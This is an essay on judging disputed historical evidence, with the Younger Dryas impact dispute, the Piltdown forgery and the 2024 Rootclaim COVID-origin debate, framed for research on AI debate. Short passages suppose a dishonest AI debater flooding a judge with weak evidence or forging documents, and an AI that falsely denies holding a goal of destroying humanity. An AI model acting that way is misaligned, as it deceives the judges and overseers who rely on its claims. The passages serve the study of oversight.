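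Sweatman, Powell and colleagues, in *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.’s comprehensive Gish gallop*, accused the reviewers of piling up weak arguments (a "Gish gallop"). They said the review contained no new evidence, and that refuting the hypothesis would take an observation that clearly contradicted it. Sweatman (2024), in *Rejection of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, described most of the remaining disagreements as matters of interpretation, such as how to read radiocarbon dates. The critics answered in November 2024, and the dispute continues. The online programme *GSA Connects 2026* lists a critics' session on cosmic impact claims at the Geological Society of America's meeting on 11 October 2026.

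The best argument for an impact is that several unusual materials seem to peak together in one thin layer, at sites thousands of kilometres apart, and that a team with no stake in the hypothesis found the Greenland platinum. Proponents can also explain the lack of a large crater, since an object that explodes in the air may not leave one. Powell (2022), in *Premature rejection in science*, compares the hypothesis to continental drift, which he also thinks scientists rejected too soon.

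The critics' best argument is that the markers are not reliably present where the hypothesis requires them and also turn up in layers of the wrong age. The cooling doesn't seem to need an exceptional cause either, since similar cold spells happened many times during the last ice age and at the end of earlier ones. The comparison with continental drift is also weaker than it looks, because Wegener's opponents could see the matching coastlines, while the two sides of the Younger Dryas dispute can't agree on whether some of the traces are there.

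### Why a long list may add little

Several markers can peak together without an impact. If platinum-bearing dust, spherules and soot all settle at a steady rate while the sediment around them temporarily builds up at a fifth of its usual speed, each will be about five times as concentrated in that layer. The Alvarez team originally planned to use this effect to time the boundary clay, and the *PLOS One* editors raised the same possibility about the shocked quartz. If slow sedimentation explains the first peak, the other two are to be expected, and a judge who multiplies three likelihood ratios will greatly overstate the evidence for an impact.

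The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. West and James Kennett co-wrote the original proposal, the 2017 platinum paper and both of the retracted 2025 papers. Albert Goodyear co-wrote the original proposal and the 2012 "independent evaluation" that answered Surovell. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but a group with a mistaken idea of what a spherule looks like can repeat the mistake at every site. In 2025 another journal retracted a paper by West, Kennett, Moore and others about an airburst over a Bronze Age city (Bunch, LeCompte and colleagues, 2025, *Retraction Note*).

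A search for many markers at many sites will also produce some matches by chance. Suppose that researchers take ten samples at each site and look for eight unrelated markers, each of which peaks in one sample for some local reason. The chance that at least one marker peaks in the boundary sample is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. About 28 of 50 such sites would appear to support an impact even if none had occurred.

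If the researchers instead require three or more markers to peak in the boundary sample, the chance falls to about 4%, and only about two of the 50 sites would qualify. Kennett and colleagues similarly argue that isolated peaks occur elsewhere but only the boundary layer has distinct peaks in several markers. That would be a good reply if the markers were independent and the proponents had applied the rule from the start. Holliday and colleagues object that many of the main papers identified the layer from only one or a few markers.

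### What an outside judge could have noticed

Someone with no training in geology could see some of the differences from the end-Cretaceous case. Geologists had found the iridium layer in many parts of the world within two years of the Alvarez paper, but two years after the Younger Dryas proposal, an outside team reported that it could not reproduce the spherule findings. The Alvarez team had also measured iridium in the rock around the boundary clay, which showed how unusual the clay was, whereas Younger Dryas researchers often concentrated on the layer where they expected to find traces of the impact.

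The end-Cretaceous traces also pointed to a single object. Separate estimates of its size roughly agreed, and researchers later found a matching crater. By contrast, National Geographic (2013) described three recent findings about the Younger Dryas, one of which pointed to an impact in Quebec and another to a rare iron meteorite rather than a comet. Each might be evidence of some event, but they don't support one another unless a single event could have produced them all. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Uncover New Evidence of Ancient Airbursts*, Kennett acknowledged that there had previously been no evidence of even a possible crater from the event. The lack of a crater is only weak evidence against an airburst, but it leaves proponents without the kind of evidence that linked the end-Cretaceous traces.

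In an AI debate, a dishonest debater could list a dozen markers from 50 sites, and an honest opponent with a word limit could not answer them all. The opponent would probably do better to show that many of them share a weakness, such as reliance on the same laboratory or a lack of samples from other layers. The judge could borrow from the Lubbock Lake test by making both debaters state what counts as a spherule, and which sample should contain spherules, before either sees the results.

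## Piltdown Man and planted evidence

Decay, coincidence and researchers' mistakes can all make a trace misleading, and someone can also make a false trace on purpose. Cleland thinks this is hard to do well, for the same reason that crimes are hard to hide: a forger who plants a few traces of something that never happened will usually leave others that reveal the forgery. She adds, following Lewis, that there will usually also be evidence that a genuine trace is genuine.

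In the essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about lies in general. He imagines someone falsely telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach. The geologist might see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough. The liar doesn't know what geologists know about pebbles, so he can't tell which details would give him away. A liar may also need more lies to protect the first one, as when someone invents a business trip and then has to invent a client.

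Yudkowsky did not claim that liars always get caught. In a follow-up essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, he changed the example to someone who claims that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. He then reported a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so the lie would probably have worked.

Piltdown Man is a good test of the argument because the forgery lasted 41 years and investigators later worked out in detail how it was made.

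### A human skull with an ape's jaw

In February 1912 Charles Dawson, a solicitor and amateur collector, wrote to Arthur Smith Woodward, keeper of geology at what is now the Natural History Museum in London. Dawson said he had found part of a thick, possibly human skull. The two men dug together that summer in a gravel pit near Piltdown, in Sussex, and in December they presented a new human ancestor, *Eoanthropus dawsoni*, to the Geological Society. They had pieces of a human-like braincase and part of an ape-like lower jaw with two molars, along with stone tools and animal fossils that suggested a date early in the Pleistocene, the period that includes the ice ages.

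Some anatomists objected immediately. David Waterston thought the skull was human and the jaw came from an ape, and the American zoologist Gerrit Miller later classified the ape as a new fossil species. Both thought the skull and jaw had ended up in the same gravel by accident.

*Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues, 1955) explains why Woodward's view seemed stronger. The jaw had turned up within a yard of a piece of the skull and was similar in colour. Its molars had the flat wear of human teeth, which is unusual in apes. The joint that would have shown whether the jaw fitted the skull was missing. Waterston and Miller therefore had to suppose that an unknown English ape had chewed like a human, and that its jaw had ended up beside a human skull that lacked one. The find also fitted British experts' belief that a large brain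 had evolved early (Australian Museum, *The Piltdown Man Hoax*).

In August 1913 the anatomist Arthur Keith publicly ridiculed Woodward's reconstruction of the skull. Less than three weeks later Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest helping with the dig, found a canine tooth remarkably like the one Woodward had modelled for the jaw. The find silenced many critics. De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues think the forger planted the tooth in direct response to the argument (*New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’*, 2016).

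In 1915 Dawson reported another molar and more skull fragments from a second site, about 3 kilometres away. He never revealed exactly where it was, and he died the following year. The new finds persuaded some of the doubters, because a human skull and an ape's jaw might end up together by chance at one site but were very unlikely to do so at two.

That reasoning was sound against an accidental mixture, but it left out forgery. Suppose a second find of this kind had a 20% chance if *Eoanthropus* was real, and a 1% chance if the first site was an accidental mixture. The second find would then favour a real creature over an accident by 20 to 1. But a forger who had succeeded once might well try again. If the chance of that was also 20%, the second find would favour a fake over an accident by the same 20 to 1, and it would not help distinguish a real creature from a fake.

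A few people did doubt the finds from the second site. In 1922 Aleš Hrdlička suggested that the new molar had come from the first site and that somebody had mixed up the specimens. In 1933 Hans Weinert argued that one of the new skull fragments belonged to the first skull. Both were probably right about where the pieces came from.

### Fossils beyond the forger's reach

From the 1920s on, palaeontologists found many more early relatives of humans in Africa, China and Java. Hazell (1959), in *The Elimination of Piltdown Man*, describes them as ape-like except for their jaws and teeth, which resembled those of modern humans. Piltdown Man had the opposite combination. Some researchers therefore proposed that two lines had evolved in parallel, which left it unclear which line was the ancestor of modern humans.

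Hardly anyone suspected that Piltdown Man was a fraud, which is the only sense in which its authenticity went "virtually unchallenged for 41 years", as the Australian Museum puts it. By 1950 the experts disagreed about almost everything else. Franz Weidenreich had dismissed the creature altogether, several others thought the remains came from two separate fossil species, and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark wanted to suspend judgment until someone found more material. Some still accepted *Eoanthropus* as a human ancestor.

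The conflict with genuine fossils is probably the part of the Piltdown story that best supports Cleland and Yudkowsky. The forger could choose what went into a gravel pit in Sussex, but not what other people would dig up in Java. However, enough of these fossils took decades to accumulate, and they didn't show that anyone had committed fraud. They would have conflicted less with an accidental mixture of a fossil human and a fossil ape than they did with a single creature.

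### How the forgery came apart

The first chemical test did not expose the fake. Buried bones slowly absorb fluorine from groundwater, so among bones from the same site the older ones usually contain more. In 1949 Kenneth Oakley of the museum measured the fluorine in the Piltdown bones and found too little for either the skull or the jaw to be as old as Woodward had thought. But his method was imprecise for very small samples and could not distinguish late Pleistocene bones from modern ones. In 1950 he and a colleague published the conclusion that the skull and jaw "are of the same age", as quoted in a Clark University list of Piltdown papers. For a few years the chemistry seemed to support the view that they belonged together, although it also made the creature implausibly recent for an ancestor.

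Oakley had also noticed that the dentine, the tissue beneath a tooth's enamel, was pure white under a very thin dark stain. It looked no more altered than the dentine of a recent tooth.

Joseph Weiner, an anthropologist at Oxford, then suggested that somebody had faked the jaw. He filed down and stained a chimpanzee's teeth, and they closely resembled the Piltdown ones. He, Oakley and Le Gros Clark re-examined the specimens for signs of forgery.

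*The Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark, 1953) begins with the teeth. The molars were flatter than chewing normally makes them, and their worn surfaces had sharp edges where natural wear would have left bevelled ones. The two molars in the jaw had worn at different angles, so their surfaces did not line up. Under a microscope, the canine and the molar from the second site had fine scratches, as if from an abrasive. The canine was even more suspicious because its root showed that it had barely finished growing into the jaw, yet its crown was as worn as an old animal's.

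New fluorine measurements, mostly from larger samples, showed a difference between the skull and the jaw. The skull contained about 0.1% fluorine, like late Pleistocene bones from the area, while the jaw contained less than 0.03%. The team also measured nitrogen, which bone loses as its protein decays. Fresh bone contained 4.1%, the jaw 3.9% and the skull an average of 1.4%. The teeth also contained far more nitrogen than the skull, which counts against the possibility that the jaw's nitrogen came from a gelatine preservative applied by museum staff. The porous skull should have absorbed more preservative than the dense teeth.

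The staining was further evidence of deliberate work. Iron had coloured the skull all the way through, but the jaw had much less iron below the surface. Dawson had told Woodward that he had dipped the first skull fragments in potassium bichromate, in the mistaken belief that it would harden them. Those fragments contained chromate, but the skull fragments found later that summer did not. The jaw was also found later, in Woodward's presence, so it should have had no chromate either. The chromate in the jaw therefore suggested that someone had stained it to match the skull before burying it.

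In 1953 the team still thought the skull might be a genuine late Pleistocene fossil. By 1955 they had concluded that nothing from the site was authentic. The jaw was almost certainly an orangutan's, the black coating on the canine was paint, and someone had shaped a supposed bone tool with a steel knife. Tests of radioactivity and fluorine indicated that some of the animal fossils had come from abroad.

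Sixty years later, De Groote and colleagues looked for evidence of how many forgers there had been. They recovered DNA from the canine and from the molar at the second site, and the short stretches they could compare were identical. This was mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit from their mothers, so two related orangutans could also have matched. The team got no DNA from the jaw, but the shape of its molars beneath the enamel suggested that the molar from the second site matched one of them and came from the other side of the same animal's mouth. They think a single orangutan from Borneo is highly likely to have supplied the ape material for both sites.

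Scans also revealed the same methods across the specimens. Someone had packed gravel into several of the bones and teeth, plugged the openings with small pebbles, and used a similar putty to repair bones from both sites. De Groote and colleagues attribute the work to one forger, most likely Dawson. He is the only person known to have been directly involved with the second site, and nobody found anything at the first when he was absent. They could not exclude an accomplice, and the case against Dawson is still circumstantial.

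### Why it took so long

Most of this evidence existed in 1912, and some of it was soon published. A 1914 X-ray of the canine shows grains of gravel inside the tooth. In 1916 a dental surgeon, W. C. Lyne, pointed out that the tooth was too young to be so worn.

According to Hazell, the dental anatomist Arthur Underwood scornfully rejected Lyne's argument, and Keith sided with Underwood. Underwood's X-rays had apparently shown secondary dentine, which a tooth forms in response to long wear. If he was right, the wear had to be natural. The 1953 team found no secondary dentine, and Weiner and colleagues thought the earlier report had probably distracted people from the possibility that the tooth had been filed. Lyne had suggested only that the canine might be a milk tooth.

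Few people could check such claims. The museum kept the originals locked away, and most anatomists worked from casts, which copy the shape of a tooth but not its chemistry or the white dentine under the stain. De Groote and colleagues suggest that wider access might have exposed the fraud earlier. That seems likely, but restricted access can't fully explain the delay. A good cast should have shown that the two molars had worn at different angles, and Weiner and Le Gros Clark went back to the casts before they asked to see the originals.

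A bigger obstacle was that both explanations the experts were comparing, a single creature and an accidental mixture, assumed that the bones were genuine. A smoking gun can only decide among the hypotheses being considered, and until forgery was one of them, an overworn young tooth only raised the question of how the animal had chewed. Once Weiner had proposed forgery, the team knew to drill deeper into the jaw and to measure its nitrogen, a test nobody had seriously tried because experts thought organic content was a poor guide to age. Improved instruments helped, but someone could have drilled deeper or put the teeth under a microscope decades earlier.

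Cleland was therefore right that a fake past event tends to leave evidence of the fakery, but that evidence may not be recognised for a long time. If Dawson was the forger, his fraud was not exposed until 37 years after his death. *An Appraisal of the Case Against* calls the fraud a major factor in holding back the study of human origins for more than a quarter of a century, although it is hard to know how fast the field would have moved without it.

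We also can't infer from Piltdown how often forgeries are detected. We know it was a forgery only because someone exposed it, and a better fake might still be in a museum, labeled as genuine.

### Forgery in a debate

A dishonest AI debater needs its invented evidence to go undetected only until the verdict, which may come within minutes. A judge who sees only a debater's description of a document is in much the same position as an anatomist who had only a cast of the Piltdown bones. The honest debater can suggest that the document is a forgery and say where to look, which nobody did for the anatomists of 1913, but this helps only if the judge can examine the original.

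The honest debater's opponent can also make false accusations of forgery with little effort. A judge should give little weight to the mere suggestion that a document is fake, and ask what traces the forgery would have left. Weiner's accusation could have failed this test. If the jaw had contained as little nitrogen as the skull, he would have had trouble arguing that it came from a modern ape.

Some lies may leave no evidence for the judge to examine. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described an AI that falsely denies having adopted a goal that would eventually mean destroying humanity. The reader saw no way to detect the lie by checking it against other facts until the AI began to pursue the goal. Examining the AI's internal workings might provide evidence sooner, but debaters exchanging arguments would have very little to show the judge.

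## The 2024 debate on the origin of COVID-19

Investigators could re-examine the Piltdown bones 41 years later because a museum had kept them. But much of the evidence about the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is gone, or is in records that nobody outside China has seen. One explanation is that the virus passed from an animal to a person, probably through the trade in live wild animals. The other is that it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors recorded the first cases.

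Two men each staked $100,000 on the origin of COVID-19 in a debate whose result became public in February 2024. Nobody has established the origin, so we can't use the verdict to determine which debater was right. But the debaters and the judges all put numbers on the evidence, so we can see where they disagreed and by how much.

### How the debate worked

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayes' rule to disputed questions. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* reports that before the debate, Rootclaim gave an 89% probability that researchers had developed the virus and released it by accident. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions against anyone willing to debate them. Peter Miller, who calls himself a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted. He was at first neutral or slightly in favour of a lab leak, but his own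 research had changed his mind.

The two men advertised for judges on an internet forum and agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, most of it spent checking claims and writing. The loser owed $50,000 for each judge who decided against him. A judge could also declare a draw.

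The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. Both sides presented for an hour and a half, then took about three hours of questions from the judges and each other. They exchanged slides ten days before each session and written answers two days before. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genes. The recordings last at least 15 hours.

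Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin. Stansifer explained his decision in about 30,000 words and van Treuren in about 10,000. Each included a Bayesian calculation, but only as a supplement. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation suited the question, but attempted one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren thought numbers made his reasoning easier to inspect but no more objective.

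### Cases around the market

Miller's best evidence was where the first known patients worked. The first five officially confirmed cases were all vendors at the Huanan Seafood Market, and about half of the first 40 patients had some link to it. The market sold live wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and pass it on.

About one Wuhan resident in 10,000 was a vendor at the Huanan market, so Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear among the vendors at 1 in 10,000. He put the chance at 40% for a virus that came from an animal sold in Wuhan, because 7 of the city's 17 wildlife shops were in the market. The two figures give a likelihood ratio of 4,000 to 1 in favour of a natural origin. Stansifer kept the 1 in 10,000 but lowered the 40% to 20%, which gives 2,000 to 1. Van Treuren's ratio was 1,000 to 1.

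Wilf's figure was 2 to 1. He argued that the virus had spread unnoticed until someone carried it into the market, where crowds, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces helped it spread. Several new outbreaks also began at seafood markets when China had no known local cases, and nobody thinks an animal started those. Miller replied that the virus had arrived on imported goods in those outbreaks, and that at Huanan it had spread no faster than elsewhere, with cases doubling about every three and a half days.

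The blogger Scott Alexander held the stakes and later published his own estimates. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander (2024) describes how Chinese researchers traced the best-known of these outbreaks, at Beijing's Xinfadi market, to a stall selling imported salmon. Wilf answered that imported goods go to many kinds of places, so something about markets still needs explaining. Wilf's examples make 1 in 10,000 hard to defend, because that figure treats a market vendor like any other resident, but they don't establish the right number.

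Wilf also thought the judges had overestimated the chance that a natural pandemic would start at this market. He put that chance below 3%, partly because most of the known jumps from animals in the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004 had happened at restaurants and other food businesses. Alexander cites warnings about live-animal markets published as early as 2004. Wilf said it would be overconfident to put the chance of a lab-leak pandemic starting at the market below 1%. If we take his two limits as estimates, the ratio is 3 to 1, about 1,300 times smaller than Miller's. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 13 for a natural origin and 100 for a lab leak.

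All of this assumes the early cases are a fair sample. If doctors looked for the disease mainly in people connected to the market, they would have found a cluster there wherever the virus came from. According to Alexander, investigators noticed the link to the market on 30 December 2019 and added it to the diagnostic criteria on 3 January. Michael Worobey, a biologist who mapped the December cases, looked at hospital patients from before anyone suspected the market, and 10 of the earliest 19 had a link to it.

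Michael Weissman, a physicist who favours a lab leak, found a different sign of bias. Patients with no known link to the market lived closer to it, on average, than patients with a link. He would expect the reverse if infections had spread outwards from the market, so he suspects that doctors found many of the unlinked patients because those patients lived nearby. Alexander suggests instead that vendors infected people in neighbouring restaurants, while shoppers came from all over the city. Either account could explain the pattern, so the pattern does little to decide between them, and the hospital records are a better test.

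Swabs taken inside the market have a sampling problem too. Miller gave a ratio of about 33 to 1 for the concentration of positive samples near the wildlife stalls, while Wilf thought investigators had simply taken more samples there. Neither judge counted the pattern in his main calculation. When the biologist Jesse Bloom checked which animals' DNA appeared most often alongside the virus, a species of bass ranked first and raccoon dogs ranked near the bottom. Fish can't catch COVID-19, so infected people had probably contaminated the area around the tanks. Wilf said the swabs therefore gave no evidence that raccoon dogs were infected, while Miller said they couldn't rule it out, because the same method had linked the virus most strongly to a fish.

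### The furin cleavage site

The virus that causes COVID-19 can enter a cell only after an enzyme cuts its spike protein. The protein has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that furin, an enzyme in human airways, can cut. An insertion of 12 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, created this site, which is absent from all of the virus's hundreds of known close relatives.

Deigin connected this to a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE, in which the Wuhan Institute of Virology and American partners planned to collect bat coronaviruses and add furin cleavage sites to them. The funder rejected the proposal, but Deigin thought the institute might have gone ahead with other money. He also pointed out that the insertion twice codes for the amino acid arginine with the letters CGG, which is common in human genes and unusual in viruses.

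Miller replied that insertions of this length happen in nature. The coronavirus HKU1, for example, has a 15-nucleotide insertion in almost the same place. He also thought the site did not look engineered. Virologists had expected its sequence to work poorly, and a better-known alternative was available. The insertion also begins partway through a three-letter unit of the genetic code, which serves no obvious purpose. A synthetic biologist told Alexander that he would never have chosen the repeated CGG. Deigin answered that researchers studying how pandemics begin might deliberately copy the untidy sites that evolution produces.

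Multiplying each person's ratios for the insertion, the odd sequence and the CGG spelling gives a combined ratio in favor of a lab leak of 25 to 1 for Wilf, 20 to 1 for Stansifer and about 4 to 1 for van Treuren. Miller's combined ratio is 200 to 1 against a lab leak. He reached it partly by multiplying a 1 in 10 chance that an engineer would choose one odd feature of the sequence by a 1 in 20 chance for another. These chances aren't independent, because a laboratory testing unusual sites might well choose both features.

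Wilf argued that there is a limit to how strongly any feature of the furin cleavage site can count against a lab leak. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the researchers set out to copy whatever nature does. Then any feature of the site, however strange, is at least a twentieth as likely under a lab leak as under a natural origin. The likelihood ratio favoring a natural origin therefore can't exceed 20 to 1, and nobody has to estimate which amino acids engineers would choose.

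The furin cleavage site could also be counted twice as evidence. A coronavirus without one might never have caused a pandemic, so we should expect to find something like it in any coronavirus that did. Van Treuren assumed that a serious natural coronavirus pandemic happens once every 66 years, and Stansifer assumed once every 160 years. These rates already account for the rarity of such viruses, so only how the site came to be there remains as evidence.

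### A coronavirus laboratory in the same city

The institute is about six miles from the market and was doing more coronavirus research than almost any other laboratory in the world. Wilf estimated a 1.5% chance that a natural pandemic would begin in Wuhan, by comparing the city's population with the urban population of East Asia. Miller estimated 3%, and perhaps as much as 10% because the city is a centre of the wildlife trade. The judges estimated 1% and 2.5%. All four therefore accepted that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would be a notable coincidence.

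Alexander notes that the Wuhan Institute of Virology opened in 1956, did not originally specialise in coronaviruses, and collected most of its samples in Yunnan, about a thousand miles away. Local bats therefore don't explain why the outbreak began in the same city as the institute.

The judges began with higher odds of a lab leak than Wilf did. On the assumption that the institute was working with the virus, van Treuren started at 165 to 1 for a leak, Stansifer at 128 to 1, and Wilf at 80 to 1. The judges' odds were higher because they thought natural pandemics were rarer than Wilf did, even though he thought an accident was more likely than they did.

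Participants found it much harder to agree on whether the institute had such a virus. No virus in its known catalogue is close enough to turn into the pandemic virus. The closest relative yet found, BANAL-52, came from Laos after the pandemic had begun. Deigin said that laboratories often have a backlog of unpublished samples. To allow for the missing virus, Wilf and Stansifer multiplied the odds of a lab leak by 0.5, van Treuren by 0.01 and Miller by 0.001. The two judges, Stansifer and van Treuren, reached the same verdict even though they differed by a factor of 50 on one of its main inputs.

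A leak didn't have to involve engineering, since a worker could have caught an unmodified virus from a sample. If that happened, many of Miller's objections no longer apply, but neither does most of the argument based on the furin cleavage site. In a comment on the statistics blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025), Weissman says he therefore divides each hypothesis into narrower ones, separating a jump at the market from other natural origins.

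### Six calculations from the same evidence

The table converts the published estimates into odds. It includes Daniel Filan, another viewer who did his own calculation. Each person also used a few smaller factors, so the columns don't multiply exactly to the final odds.

| | Starting odds, if the institute had the virus | First cases at the market | Furin cleavage site | Doubts that the institute could or would make the virus | Final odds |
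|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 to 1 lab | 2 to 1 natural | 25 to 1 lab | 5 to 1 natural | 533 to 1 lab |
| Van Treuren | 165 to 1 lab | 1,000 to 1 natural | 4 to 1 lab | 2,000 to 1 natural | 285 to 1 natural |
| Stansifer | 128 to 1 lab | 2,000 to 1 natural | 20 to 1 lab | 333 to 1 natural | 1,300 to 1 natural |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 lab | 500 to 1 natural | 25 to 1 lab | 6 to 1 natural | 17 to 1 natural |
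| Filan | 5 to 1 lab | 333 to 1 natural | 24 to 1 lab | 25 to 1 natural | 25 to 1 natural |
| Miller | 4 to 1 lab | 4,000 to 1 natural | 200 to 1 natural | 1 billion to 1 natural | about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 natural |

Wilf's and Miller's final odds differ by a factor of more than 10²³. Over a third of that gap, counted in powers of ten, comes from Miller's doubts about the institute. He listed eight separate obstacles, gave each a number, and multiplied the numbers. He meant this as a parody. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak, to show where the evidence would lead if nobody allowed for human error, and Miller was responding to that. Alexander later apologised for presenting Miller's numbers as his real opinion. Wilf later asked Alexander to use his adjusted figures, but Miller didn't bother to supply any.

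The estimates of the four people who weren't debating still differed by a factor of nearly 80. That didn't change anyone's conclusion, because all four clearly favored a natural origin. If their average had been closer to even odds, the same spread would have put them on opposite sides.

Wilf claims that the case for natural origin depends on the market, and the table mostly supports him. Replacing Alexander's market ratio with Wilf's 2 to 1, with nothing else changed, moves Alexander's conclusion from 94% natural to 94% lab leak. The same substitution moves van Treuren's to 64% lab leak, while Stansifer's still favors natural origin at 57%. But a market ratio of only 4 to 1, far below Miller's 4,000 to 1, would have kept both judges' results in favor of natural origin.

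### Rootclaim's objections

Wilf didn't change his mind, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a lab leak to 94%. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complains that his side lost because it deliberately avoided extreme probabilities while Miller didn't. When the judges couldn't tell who was right, Wilf says, they settled on "some average of the two", which favoured the side with the more extreme probabilities.

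The judges' figures partly fit this complaint. Their ratios for the 12-nucleotide insertion were 20 and 25, close to Wilf's 20, while their market ratios were much closer to Miller's. But Stansifer used Miller's market figure of 1 in 10,000 unchanged rather than averaging. Both judges also said their verdicts didn't depend on the arithmetic.

Wilf's general point about extreme numbers is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Miller's reasoning about vendors is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a leaked virus had a 10% chance of first appearing at the market. The overall chance of a leaked virus first appearing there then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and Miller's ratio drops from 4,000 to about 40. Even with a ratio of 40, van Treuren's calculation would still give a 92% probability of natural origin, and Stansifer's would give 96%.

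He also argued that nobody should find overwhelming evidence on both sides. If a hypothesis is true, the chance of meeting evidence that favours its rival by 10,000 to 1 is at most 1 in 10,000. If someone thinks the market is overwhelming evidence for one origin and the furin cleavage site is overwhelming evidence for the other, they have probably made a mistake. Smaller coincidences are less suspicious, because someone who examines fifty features of a virus should expect one of them to be a 1 in 50 oddity.

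Critics of the natural-origin case have continued to check its probability estimates. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman goes through Alexander's estimates line by line and thinks he misused Bayes' rule. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues had published odds of 99 to 1 that the two earliest strains came from separate jumps from animals. Alexander reports that these odds fell to 6 to 1 after someone found an error in the code.

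Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reach similar answers independently. Wilf doubted that this would persuade many people, though he had no better idea. The test would still be useful, because a large disagreement would show that the answer depended on who was using the method, although agreement wouldn't prove the method right.

### Preparation and skill

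In his closing argument, Wilf said that Miller had put in far more time and probably knew more about COVID-19's origins than anyone in the world. Miller seemed to remember every study and often had slides ready for the exact challenge someone raised. Wilf now wants a written format, with more time for research and regular feedback from the judges. Miller declined a rematch.

Cross-examination was most useful for removing bad evidence. Wilf had cited a patient known as Mr Chen, whose recorded illness on 8 December came before the first market case. Miller presented an account in which Chen went to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught COVID-19 about a week later. Wilf questioned the source and said that somebody outside the market must have infected Chen even if the later date was right. If Miller is right, the case no longer supports a lab leak, but removing it doesn't strengthen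 the evidence for an animal origin.

The format also let some mistakes through. Miller claimed that growing the virus in a certain kind of laboratory mouse would have left a telltale mutation, but he had confused two kinds of mice. Exchanging slides ten days in advance hadn't exposed the error, though he admitted it when he noticed it.

It is hard to say how much of the result was due to skill. Miller had studied the evidence before choosing his side, and that study may explain both his command of the details and the strength of his case. An experimenter could separate the effect of skill from that of the evidence by having each debater argue both answers before different judges. Nobody did that here, although AI debaters can do it easily.

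### Where the assessments stand

Two years after the verdict, there was still no agreed answer. In 2026 Science-Based Medicine wrote that intelligence agencies were divided between the two hypotheses and could not reach a confident conclusion without more evidence, while scientists had consistently favoured an animal origin. It also reported a new review by 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on new pathogens. Janik (2026), in *The Math Doesn't Lie*, dates the review to February 2026 and argues that formal probability supports a conclusion the members were unwilling to draw.

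The virologist Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, considers the evidence consistent with a jump at the Huanan market and incompatible with every lab-leak hypothesis proposed so far, though she accepts that the evidence is incomplete. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes Ashish Jha, who worked on COVID-19 in the Biden White House, as saying that he once thought the virus was almost surely natural but now thinks a leak is more likely because of information he has seen. This is one former official's opinion, and others can evaluate it only if they can see the information too.

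Counting opinions can also exaggerate the independent support for a conclusion. Around the time of the verdict, a group of experienced forecasters put the probability of a natural origin at about 75%. They named the Rootclaim debate among the ten sources they had found most interesting, so their estimate isn't a fully independent check on the judges.

### Missing records

The most useful evidence about an animal origin would have been an infected animal. Alexander says the authorities killed the animals at the market without testing any raccoon dogs, and told nearby farms to kill theirs. Antibody tests on the people who handled raccoon dogs might have helped in early 2020, but nobody is known to have done them. They would be useless now, because a positive result could come from a later, ordinary case of COVID-19.

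Wilf treated the failure to find an infected animal as 4 to 1 evidence for a lab leak. That would be right if investigators had a 75% chance of finding one under a natural origin. Miller and both judges used a ratio of 1, which is closer to the truth if nobody tested the species most likely to have been infected. During the SARS outbreak, researchers did test civets, but most of the farms and markets they checked had no infected ones.

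Investigators looking for earlier human cases went through 76,253 records of illness in Wuhan from the two months before the first official case. They picked out 92 that might have been COVID-19 and rejected all of them after a closer look. They also tested blood from 67 of those patients and found no antibodies, but they drew the blood more than a year later, when antibodies from an infection might have faded. Alexander puts more weight on about 30,000 blood samples that donors had given in autumn 2019, which all tested negative.

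The institute has not shared its whole database, which Wilf counted as 2 to 1 evidence for a leak. He gave the same ratio to the lack of published contact tracing, while Miller gave both a ratio of 1. Officials also denied that the market sold raccoon dogs, until outside scientists produced a virologist's photograph from 2014 and a Chinese researcher's survey of the stalls. Since the government concealed evidence about both the market and the laboratory, it may have been trying to avoid blame of any kind. If it would have been equally secretive whichever origin was true, its secrecy is not evidence for either one.

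Secrecy still affects the rest of the evidence, because the released records may not be a fair sample of what existed. The authorities released the early patients' addresses, which pointed to the market. A lab-leak supporter can say the authorities released them for that reason, and a critic can reply that the same authorities had been trying to hide the wildlife trade, but nobody can settle this from the addresses alone.

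This differs from the local underdetermination that Turner described, in which natural processes have probably erased the evidence for good. The dead animals and faded antibodies may be losses of that kind, but a laboratory notebook or a list of infected vendors could still exist. A judge in 2024 couldn't read either, and a debater could honestly say only what they would probably contain under each hypothesis and why nobody had produced them.

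## AI debates in which the judge sees only fragments

The judges of the COVID-19 debate could not read the laboratory's notebooks, and nobody could tell them afterwards whether they had chosen correctly. Researchers can set up a smaller version of this problem in which they know the answer. They show a picture or a story to two debaters but not to the judge, let the debaters reveal small pieces of it that they cannot alter, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

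### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

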